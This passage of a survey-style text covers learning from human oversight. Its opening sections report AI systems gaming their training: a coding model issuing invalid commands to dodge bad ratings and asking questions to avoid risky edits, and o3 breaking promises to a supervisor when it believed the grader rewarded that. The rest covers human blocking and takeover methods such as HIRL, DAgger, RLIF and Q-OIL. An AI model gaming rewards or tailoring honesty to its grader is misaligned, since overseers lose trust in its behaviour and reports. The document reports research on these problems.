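Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad ratings. The training program originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so Composer began to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward.

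Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get work done. This is plausible for code that has to run, but less convincing for personal advice, where the users who tried the new GPT-4o gave it good ratings.

### Siding with the grader

A model can earn reward by learning habits that happen to score well. It can also work out what its grader, the system that scores its answers, wants. The two are hard to tell apart, because graders usually reward what users and developers want too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by giving models false beliefs:

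1. The researchers generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one programming style, such as double quotation marks, and users prefer the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks. If the first copy used double quotation marks in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, the difference would be 40 points in the grader's favour.

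Putting the preferences in the prompt might have led the model to respond as though it were being tested. The documents also had to describe users as having the opposite preference, because a model given only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI applied this method to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the model's tendency to follow the grader instead of users grew during training. Its tendency to follow the grader also grew when the documents described a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership. The results changed much less during training when the conflict was between users and the leadership, with no grader involved.

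Another experiment put the grader and the leadership in conflict over honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Stage of training | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

So late in training, the model could look honest or dishonest depending on what it believed the grader wanted. The 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents.

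The grader in these documents was a program that scored code automatically. When thumbs-up ratings are the reward, the user is the grader, and siding with the grader means pleasing the user at the moment of rating, even if this harms the user's longer-term interests.

The trend in o3 comes from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by changing the tests. On one measure of programming style, the average difference in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

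## HIRL: a person blocks catastrophic actions in Atari games

In the methods described so far, people respond to behaviour that has already happened. That is too late if the behaviour breaks the robot or injures someone. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) asked whether an agent could learn a task without causing any catastrophes. Its scheme, HIRL (Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning), lets a person see each action before it takes effect and stop it.

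### Why experience cannot warn of a first mistake

A reinforcement learning agent normally learns that an action is harmful by taking it or a similar one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell beforehand which is which, so any rule that picks the right one would pick the wrong one if the two were swapped.

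Most theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake, but a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Practising in a simulator helps only if the simulator is accurate, and Saunders and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate people well enough. The agent could also do nothing when it is unsure, but *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) shows that if everything the agent meets is very unfamiliar, it has no safe way to find out when acting would be beneficial, which leaves outside help as the remaining option.

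### Blocking the action and penalising the attempt

Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) had already described the basic idea in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, using a small grid with lava pits. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the overseer cancels the move and the agent stays where it is. It also receives a reward of −200 or less, so it learns to avoid the lava without ever entering it. Their experiments used a program as the overseer.

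HIRL put real people in this role. At each time step:

1. The agent observes the state s and proposes an action a.
2. If the person considers the action catastrophic, the program sends a safe action to the game instead and gives the agent a penalty in place of the reward. Otherwise the action goes ahead.
3. The program stores s, a and whether the person blocked the action.

"Catastrophic" means unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it must not hit a pedestrian. The overseer therefore does not block ordinary mistakes. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026), people supervising a construction robot follow a similar rule and do not step in to correct slightly inferior behaviour.

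Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so Saunders and colleagues chose an outcome to forbid in each of three games.

| Game | Forbidden outcome | What happened to a blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's paddle gets close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moved up instead |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The agent made the same move without firing |
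| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | The agent had to choose again |

The experiments test HIRL under favourable conditions. Two of the researchers acted as expert overseers. The researchers chose catastrophes that are easy to see coming and that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier.

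### Handing over to a classifier

An agent needs millions of frames to master a game, which is too many for a person to watch. In HIRL, the person therefore watches only long enough to train a replacement, which Saunders and colleagues call the Blocker.

1. **Human oversight, 4.5 hours.** A new agent starts to play, with the game slowed down so that the person can react. The person blocks every catastrophic action.
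2. **Training the Blocker.** The game stops while a neural network learns to predict, from the screen and the proposed action, whether the person would have blocked it.
3. **Blocker oversight, 12 to 24 hours.** The game runs at normal speed, and the Blocker checks every action.

The Blocker gives each action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks any that score above a threshold. Suppose two dangerous actions score 0.9 and 0.2, while three safe ones score 0.3, 0.1 and 0.02.

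| Threshold | Safe actions blocked (false alarms) | Dangerous actions allowed (misses) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.15 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 |

A false alarm makes the agent lose one move and receive an undeserved penalty, whereas a miss lets a catastrophe happen. A low threshold is therefore safer, but too many false alarms would keep the agent from learning the game. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn.

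### No catastrophes in two games, fewer in the third

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Under HIRL, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, HIRL reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, but did not reach the goal of zero.

The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents it had not been trained on. These agents had different designs, and one had earlier been trained with rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

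The first Road Runner Blocker was less reliable. It kept deaths rare early in training, but after 16 million frames the agent had reached situations that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. The Blocker failed to detect the danger there, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Dying on Level 1 could also increase the agent's score, so training reinforced deaths that the Blocker missed.

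This is distribution shift. Testing the Blocker on held-out frames from the human phase would not reveal it, because those frames come from the same early play. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further rounds as the agent's behaviour changes. In this case, they spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames among the 20,000 used for training. The retrained Blocker cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, the result given above, so a few careless labels had caused many of the earlier deaths.

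### Why agents forget a penalty

HIRL both blocks a catastrophic action and penalises the agent for it. To test whether the penalty alone would be enough, Saunders and colleagues trained other agents with human protection at first, then with penalties but no blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could win in a whole game, so causing a catastrophe could never benefit it. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but never stopped completely.

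*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) explains why agents repeat dangerous actions they had learned to avoid. As an agent gets better at avoiding a danger, examples of that danger become a tiny part of its training data. Each update to the neural network improves its predictions for the situations the agent now meets, but may spoil its predictions for others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Eventually the agent tries the dangerous action again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid it. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember that doing so is bad.

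The agents might instead have caused catastrophes by chance, because their policies chose actions partly at random. Saunders and colleagues tested this on an agent that had mastered Pong. They left the Blocker on and counted the catastrophes the agent attempted, with learning and randomness each switched on or off.

| Still learning? | Random choice of actions? | Attempted catastrophes per game |
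|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.012 |
| Yes | No | 0.079 |
| No | Yes | 0.003 |
| No | No | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, but stopping the learning did, which suggests that forgetting was the main cause. During learning, the agent's probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. Under HIRL, such lapses do no harm as long as the Blocker catches them, so the Blocker has to stay on permanently.

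Lipton and colleagues tried to prevent the forgetting itself. Their program keeps the states that came shortly before each catastrophe in a separate store and never deletes them. It trains a "fear model", F, to estimate the probability that a state will soon lead to catastrophe, drawing half of each training batch from this store and half from safe states. The agent then learns its action values from the target

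r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions available there, and λ sets the strength of the fear. This helped on simple tasks and several Atari games, but the agent must first experience catastrophes to fill the store. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) combines the two ideas, with a human-trained Blocker to stop dangerous actions and separate replay buffers for safe and unsafe experience.

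Language models can forget in a similar way. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) collected the successful answers that models had produced during reinforcement learning, then trained one fresh copy on them in their original order and another in shuffled order. The original order caused more forgetting in all six comparisons. For one model learning to program, the average success rate per problem ended 12.4 percentage points below its earlier peak with the original order, and 4.3 points below with shuffling. Replaying old successes reduced the forgetting. These models forgot how to solve problems rather than which actions to avoid, but the cause is similar, since the policy changes its own training data as it improves.

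### Why rare catastrophes cost years of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for every catastrophe the agent attempts, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120:

0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

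The total was this low because a new agent attempts catastrophes all the time. After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid them, and ρ had risen to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken

0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 111 days without a break.

The better an agent behaves, then, the longer a person has to wait for each example of what to block.

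Dangers that appear late in a task have the same effect. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that this would take a year or more of human time. At 0.8 seconds per frame, the total would be about two and a half years.

The researchers had a smaller version of this problem in Space Invaders. After its first penalties, the agent stayed at the left edge of the screen and rarely went under the other barriers, so the overseer had too few examples of it shooting those barriers to train the Blocker. Waiting for enough examples would have taken an estimated 70 hours. The researchers instead started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right, which is easy in a video game but may be dangerous with a real machine.

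Better data can also reduce the number of examples needed to train a Blocker. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) used an agent that learns a model of how its environment works and explores more randomly. In a small navigation game, a Blocker trained on this agent's behaviour was on average about 20% more accurate than one trained on an ordinary agent's.

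A person could also save time by watching only when the agent is in an unfamiliar situation. Plaut and colleagues prove that this can work in principle. Their agent asks a mentor for help in situations unlike any it has seen. Over time, its average performance approaches the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

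However, the guarantee is weak when situations have many features, and an Atari screen has thousands of pixels. With n features, the bound on the agent's total shortfall grows with time T as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten features, halving the average shortfall per step could take about four million (2²²) times as many steps.

### Mobile robots that learn from takeovers in 15 minutes

More recent methods use the person's replacement action as well as the decision to block. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained two robots this way without any task reward, simulator or earlier training. A person holding a joystick watched the robot and took over when it was about to do something wrong.

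The robot chooses an action every 0.2 seconds. During a takeover, the program records both the person's action and the one the robot would have taken. It keeps these steps in one replay buffer and the robot's unassisted steps in another, and draws equally from both so that the few corrections are not lost among the rest. Training then combines three parts:

- The program trains a value function towards +1 for the person's action and −1 for the robot's rejected action.
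- It spreads these values to other steps in the usual way, with every reward set to 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a step that leads to a state worth 1 is itself worth 0.9, and the step before that is worth 0.81.
- It adjusts the policy to choose actions with high values and also to imitate the person's corrections.

Training took 2,000 steps, or about 7 minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including delays. Peng and colleagues compared the result with behaviour cloning, a basic form of imitation learning, trained on about 2,000 steps of human demonstrations. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

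| Robot and test | Behaviour cloning | Learning from takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot: drive along an empty corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Delivery robot: avoid fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Delivery robot: avoid a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Delivery robot: stop for someone who suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |
| Delivery robot: follow a person who suddenly stops | 45% | 85% |
| Four-legged robot: follow a person who turns sharply | 0% | 100% |

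For the corridor tests, the robot learned directly from colour and depth images. Nobody had demonstrated the sharp turn during training. The robot trained by imitation lost sight of the person and could not recover, because its demonstrations contained few examples of losing sight of someone.

These results are impressive for 15 minutes, but they do not meet HIRL's standard because the robot collided or got stuck in 3 of 20 trials with fixed obstacles. Once training ends, no Blocker protects the robot, so its safety depends entirely on its learned policy.

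### When people take over too late

Methods that treat a takeover as evidence of a mistake need to know when the mistake began, and people judge this inconsistently. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked two operators to watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would intervene. More than half of the marked times differed by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

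GAINS gives a robot +10 for success and −1 for the step just before a takeover. Because similar actions may or may not lead to a takeover, GAINS learns the range of possible returns as well as the average, and uses that range to choose cautiously during training. Suppose one action returns 10 half the time and −1 otherwise, while another always returns 4. The first has the higher average, 4.5, but the average of its lowest 70% of outcomes is only about 2.1, so GAINS chooses the second.

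In a simulated task with boxes, GAINS reached a success rate of 94%, and its final policy committed no safety violations. Without its cautious choice of actions, it committed an average of 28 more violations during training. But like the penalised Atari agents, GAINS still has to make some mistakes to learn. Other researchers use the timing of takeovers as the only reward. *UniIntervene++* instead lets a learned program decide when to take over and keeps the person as a backstop.

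Late takeovers matter most in driving, where braking at the last moment may not be enough. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) show the overseer where the car will be over the next second if it continues as planned, so that the person can act before the danger arrives. They also assume that the person would prefer the same correction in the next few predicted states, and train the policy on all these comparisons. Four states worked best, and with more, the correction no longer suited the situation.

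After 12 minutes of training with real people in a driving simulator, the car completed 76% of its test drives. The person had controlled 29% of the steps. An earlier version of Peng and colleagues' method completed 46%, with the person in control for 49% of the steps. The approach assumes that the person always knows the best correction.

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a driving model on the last second before each takeover, using written warnings of the coming danger. The model then practises in a simple reconstruction of the scene, where collisions do no harm. This increased the average time to collision, a measure of safety margin, by 11.76% over the original model. A rule-based program made the takeovers in a simulator, without a human driver's delays.

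In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 11,162 takeovers by drivers of cars in Chinese cities. Some drivers had intervened too late and others unnecessarily, so the researchers created alternative versions of each manoeuvre. Some versions moved the driver's correction earlier in steps of half a second, and others were based on the car's own plans. A learned scoring model compared these with what had happened. If an alternative scored clearly higher, the driving model learned from it instead.

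The updated model succeeded in 81.6% of tests in reconstructed traffic scenes, compared with 70.9% before the update and 75.3% after simply imitating the recorded driving. The model trained on stored recordings, with no trial and error on the road.

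## Corrections as examples, interventions as penalties: HG-DAgger and RLIF

A policy trained only on demonstrations has few examples of how to recover from mistakes. Peng and colleagues' robot had this problem when it lost sight of the person it was following. Errors also build up in behaviour cloning, because a small error takes the robot into a slightly unfamiliar state, where it is more likely to make another.

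HG-DAgger learns from a takeover by copying the person's actions. RLIF treats the takeover as evidence that the robot was doing badly.

### How a small copying error grows

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives two upper limits on the damage in a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In both limits, ε is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, but it is measured over different states in each.

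If a policy has error rate ε in the states the expert visits, its total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound contains T² because both the chance of a mistake and the number of steps it can spoil grow with T. Suppose a car leaves the road at its first mistake and can never return. Over 100 steps with an error rate of 0.001, the chance of a mistake is about 0.1. A mistake can spoil up to 100 steps, so the expected extra cost is at most 0.1 × 100 = 10.

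If ε is instead the error rate in the states the policy itself visits, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on.

| States in which the error rate is 0.001 | Can the expert recover from a wrong action? | Limit | Extra cost over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's | Does not matter | T²ε | 10 |
| The policy's own | Yes, at a cost of 1 (u = 1) | uTε | 0.1 |
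| The policy's own | No, it spoils the whole task (u = 100) | uTε | 10 |

The lower limit therefore holds only if the task allows recovery and the policy is accurate in the situations its own actions lead to. Demonstrations alone provide little training in those situations.

### DAgger: the right action in the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for "Dataset Aggregation"), collects the missing examples:

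1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the program trains a policy on the recordings.
2. The policy attempts the task, and the program records the states it visits.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those states.
4. The program adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection. It then returns to step 2.

In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person supplied the correct steering for a kart on a track floating in space. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Extra laps by the expert did not improve behaviour cloning, because they were so similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15. In Super Mario Bros., where a planning program was the expert, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings did not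 show how to get free. DAgger's policies also got stuck at first, but this added the missing examples of how to get free to their training data.

DAgger's own guarantee is the uTε limit plus a constant that does not grow with T. In the 100-step example, the constant could easily exceed 0.1, so the guarantee matters mainly for long tasks. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the guarantee also depends on how low the error can get in the states visited.

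Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that cloning can also achieve a cost that grows only in proportion to T. This requires training with the logarithmic loss, an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, and a single policy for all time steps that is capable of matching the expert. Under these conditions, no method that consults the expert during training can do better in general, although Foster and colleagues expect that such methods often help in practice.

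Imitation is harder for robots because their movements vary continuously, so a copy is never exact. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error of a simple, smooth policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system dampens disturbances by itself. For example, a 1-millimetre deviation that grew by 5% at each step would reach about 13 centimetres after 100 steps. Committing to several movements at a time or using policies that generate more varied movements reduces the problem.

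### HG-DAgger: the person decides when to take over

DAgger requires people to give the right action without being in control, which they find difficult. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that drivers rely on feeling the car respond, but turning the wheel has no effect when the policy is driving. DAgger can instead choose at random, at every step, whether to carry out the driver's action or the policy's. The car then seems to respond late and the driver overcorrects, much as a pilot can make an aircraft swing by trying to steady it.

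In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the policy drives until the person judges that the car is in an unsafe state. The person takes over, steers the car back to safety and returns control. The program stores only the person's actions during these takeovers, adds them to the earlier examples and retrains the policy after each round. Unlike in DAgger, the person is fully in control while giving these examples.

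Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between stationary cars, about 30 metres apart, on a two-lane road. They compared behaviour cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger, starting each from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 of a driver's actions. They then collected 2,000 more actions for each method in each of five rounds, except that they collected fewer for HG-DAgger in the last round because the car seldom got into trouble.

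In simulation, HG-DAgger learned fastest and most steadily. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the driver was in control less often. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag had made the driver's actions worse. They also trained and tested the methods on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board.

| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
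| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The first two policies each drove about a kilometre. Kelly and colleagues warn that this is too little data for firm conclusions. DAgger and HG-DAgger differ by only one collision and one departure.

HG-DAgger also uses the takeovers to estimate which states are dangerous. It trains several networks and records how much their outputs differ each time the driver takes over. The average difference over the last quarter of takeovers is the threshold for danger. In simulation, cars that started in states above this threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as cars that started below it.

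HG-DAgger is suitable only where a person can recognise danger and react in time. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) adds that a long takeover may lead the robot far from the states its own policy would reach, though methods of this type usually work well anyway.

Like DAgger, HG-DAgger trains the policy to reproduce the expert's actions, so both methods assume those actions are good enough to copy. A safety driver who notices a hazard late may have to slam on the brakes. Copying this teaches the car to brake hard at the last moment instead of slowing down earlier, as it should.

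### RLIF: learning to avoid being interrupted

The braking example comes from *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which argues that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. Its method, "Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback", therefore learns from the decision to take over. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues argued in 2020 that both intervening and choosing not to intervene are useful feedback.

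RLIF gives a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. It uses no other reward, whereas HIRL added its penalties for blocked actions to the game's own reward. A standard off-policy algorithm learns from all the experience, including the person's actions, without having to imitate them.

Suppose a car enters a bend too fast and the driver always takes over 20 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, entering too fast has a value of −0.99²⁰, or about −0.82. If slowing down first avoids the takeover, it has a value of 0, so the car learns to slow down even if the driver has only demonstrated emergency braking.

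The person must also interrupt a robot that does nothing. Otherwise, standing still would earn the highest possible reward.

### What the theory compares

Luo and colleagues' analysis separates how a person acts from how the person judges. The limits on how far the learned policy's return can fall short of the best possible return are

RLIF: min(V\* − V_judge, V\* − V_act) + δε/(1 − γ)

DAgger: (V\* − V_act) + δε/(1 − γ).

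V\* is the return of the best policy, V_act is the return of the person's own policy, and V_judge is the return of the policy the person uses as a standard. The person usually steps in when the robot's action is worse by more than δ. The error rate ε is how often the learned policy departs from the person's actions. For RLIF, ε is either that rate or the rate at which the learned policy departs from the standard, whichever is higher.

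Suppose that V\* is 10, V_judge is 9, V_act is 7 and the last term is 1 for both methods. Because the person judges better than they act, RLIF has the smaller bound: its policy falls short of V\* by at most 1 + 1 = 2, and DAgger's by at most 3 + 1 = 4.

A lower limit does not prove a better result on any particular task. The proof also assumes that the person would not interrupt a policy that acts as they do. In the proof, the learned policy's return differs from V_judge and from V_act by at most the last term, so V_judge and V_act can differ from each other by at most twice that term, or 2 in the example. The proof therefore gives little information about people who judge well but act very badly, with whom RLIF should be most useful.

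### Experiments with weak experts

Luo and colleagues studied this case in simulation, using programs as the experts. The three tasks were to rotate a pen with a robotic hand, move a two-legged robot forward and move a one-legged robot forward. The programs' actions ranged from good to very poor, but a separate value function usually determined when RLIF's expert took over. HG-DAgger's expert took over when its action differed enough from the robot's.

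The table gives success rates in per cent for the pen. For the other tasks, 100 is the score of a reference expert.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged robot | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Two-legged robot | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged robot | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
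| One-legged robot | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With the weakest experts, RLIF far exceeded the expert's own performance. HG-DAgger did worse than behaviour cloning, which scored 54, 44 and 65 on the three tasks, so copying poor corrections probably did harm. With the best expert for the two-legged robot, however, a version of HG-DAgger with very frequent random takeovers scored 113, about the same as RLIF.

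The comparison favours RLIF because a good judge chose when to take over, and that timing gave RLIF information. When Luo and colleagues made the judge worse, RLIF's score with the weakest expert on the two-legged task fell from 103 to 67, and then to 34 with the poorest judge. RLIF can therefore tolerate bad corrections much better than badly timed ones.

They also tested RLIF on a real robot arm, with an expert user taking over with a 3D mouse when needed. The arm inserted a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in all 20 test attempts after about 20 minutes of training. It unfolded a cloth in 95% of attempts.

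### What eight people did

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, examined how people intervene. Eight people experienced in operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, and the supervisors controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them.

The researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value function to judge these steps. The only reward was for finishing the task, so the discounted value estimates the remaining time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a value of 0.90 means success is about 10 steps away, and 0.74 means about 30.

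In the simulations for RLIF, the expert reacted to the robot's latest action, whereas people tended to step in when progress stalled. Just before a person took over, the robot's action was about as good relative to the best available one as it was at other times, but the estimated value had usually stopped rising or begun to fall over the preceding steps.

This supports RLIF's broad assumption that takeovers follow poor behaviour, but the penalised step may be no worse than any other. The algorithm has to infer from many takeovers which earlier actions caused the delay.

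Stalled progress is also only a partial explanation. In recordings set aside for testing, a rule based on recent progress identified 61% of the moments when people were intervening, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct. A rule based on the latest action identified 45%, and 11% of its predictions were correct. The study's description of the procedure mentions insufficient progress as a reason for taking over, so the participants' instructions may have contributed to the pattern. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) lists safety and personal preference as other reasons for correcting a robot, and these may matter more on a road than in a simulated workspace.

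### How good the corrections were

Teegavarapu and colleagues used the same yardstick to test HG-DAgger's assumption in three ways.

Only some of the corrections people made had a higher estimated value than the action the robot would have taken in the same state. The share ranged from 51.8%, hardly better than chance, to 69.9%, depending on the participant.

They also divided the estimated time to success after an action by the estimated time after the best action. If the best action leaves 10 steps to go and the person's action leaves 30, the score is 3. Corrections averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for demonstrations by people and 1 for the reference policy. The ratio can make small delays look serious when the robot is close to finishing, because leaving 6 steps instead of 2 gives the same score as leaving 30 instead of 10.

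The third measure covered whole takeovers. In 83.0% of them, the robot approached its goal more slowly than it would have under the reference policy, and in 30.1% it ended up further from it than when the person took over.

These results are evidence against treating every correction as an example to copy, but the measure used to judge the corrections is a learned estimate. It may undervalue a sound approach that differs from the reference policy's, such as grasping an object from the other side. Participants also worked from two camera views with simplified controls, which may have made them clumsier than they would be with a real robot.

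Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, found a related pattern in 20 demonstrations of hanging up a decorative knot. People moved the robot in much the same way each time they picked up the knot, but their movements varied more when the task required precision. Their algorithm therefore keeps the policy close to the average human action where people are consistent and lets it depart further where they vary. The algorithm reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time needed by HIL-SERL, the method covered in the next section.

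### Q-OIL: corrections as suggestions

Q-OIL (Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning) treats a correction as worth trying. RLIF penalises the step before a takeover, whereas Q-OIL rewards task completion and gives a small bonus for the person's actions during the takeover. It also weakly imitates those actions.

Giving the robot a bonus when a person takes over could teach it to make the mistakes that lead to takeovers. Suppose that each step of a 20-step takeover earns a bonus of 0.025, and the policy has learned to continue as the person did. With a discount factor of 0.99, an ordinary value function could add about 0.45 to the value of the mistake that led to the takeover, compared with a reward of 1 for success.

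Q-OIL prevents this by training two value functions. One estimates returns from the task reward alone:

Q_task(s, a) ← r + γQ_task(s′, a′).

The other adds the bonus b for the current step but takes all future value from the first:

Q_opt(s, a) ← r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′).

The policy learns to choose actions with a high Q_opt, so it favours the person's actions, but the bonus does not raise the value of the mistake that came before them. In simulation, this version worked with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with a single value function failed when the bonus was large. The bonus also has less effect on training as the robot improves and the person takes over less often.

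Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs. Q-OIL achieved the highest success rates. HG-DAgger learned something useful, but RLIF did not learn either task within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. This is compatible with RLIF's success with the peg, where an expert user supervised attempts of at most 50 steps. The longer of these two tasks took about 400 steps.

The researchers also ran the six methods with simulated supervisors. The resulting ranking exactly matched the one obtained with real people when the simulated supervisors reacted to stalled progress, but not when they reacted to the latest action. Simulations of the kind used to test RLIF may therefore be misleading about which method will work best with people.

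On three tasks with a real robot arm and one supervisor, Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the other reinforcement learning methods, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. On two further tasks with a two-armed robot, Q-OIL started from a large pretrained model that turns images and instructions into movements, and was compared with the same method without the bonus.

| Task | Success without bonus | Success with Q-OIL | Intervention rate without bonus | Intervention rate with Q-OIL |
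|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The bottle results come from 30 test attempts per method, but the coffee results come from only 10, so the difference on coffee is seven successes against three.

Q-OIL's caution is most valuable when the supervisor is weak. In simulations where the supervisor could always complete the task, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest supervisors, who completed the tasks themselves only 42% to 58% of the time.

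## HIL-SERL: corrections inside robot reinforcement learning

HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning) rewards the robot for completing the task and uses human takeovers to help it succeed, whereas RLIF uses no completion reward and learns from the timing of takeovers. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes using HIL-SERL to teach robot arms to assemble computer parts and furniture, fit a timing belt and knock a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip.

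### One training run, from photographs to takeovers

One task was to push a memory card into its slot on a computer's motherboard. Too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and too little leaves it half inserted.

A person first steers the arm with a SpaceMouse, a hand-held 3D controller, and clicks a button when the card is fully in. This typically yields 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure in about five minutes. The researchers train a classifier on these images to detect from the camera view whether the task is complete. The robot receives a reward only when the classifier detects success.

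For the memory card, the classifier was 97% accurate. Even rare errors could matter, because the robot has up to 100 steps in each attempt. If the classifier wrongly detected success in 1% of failure images, independently each time, a robot that failed throughout would still earn a reward in 63% of attempts. For some tasks, the researchers therefore added more images that the classifier had got wrong.

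The person then demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times before live training begins. The robot starts each attempt from a slightly different position and chooses ten movements a second. A controller limits how hard the robot can push, so that its early, partly random movements do no damage. The person watches and can take over with the SpaceMouse at any time.

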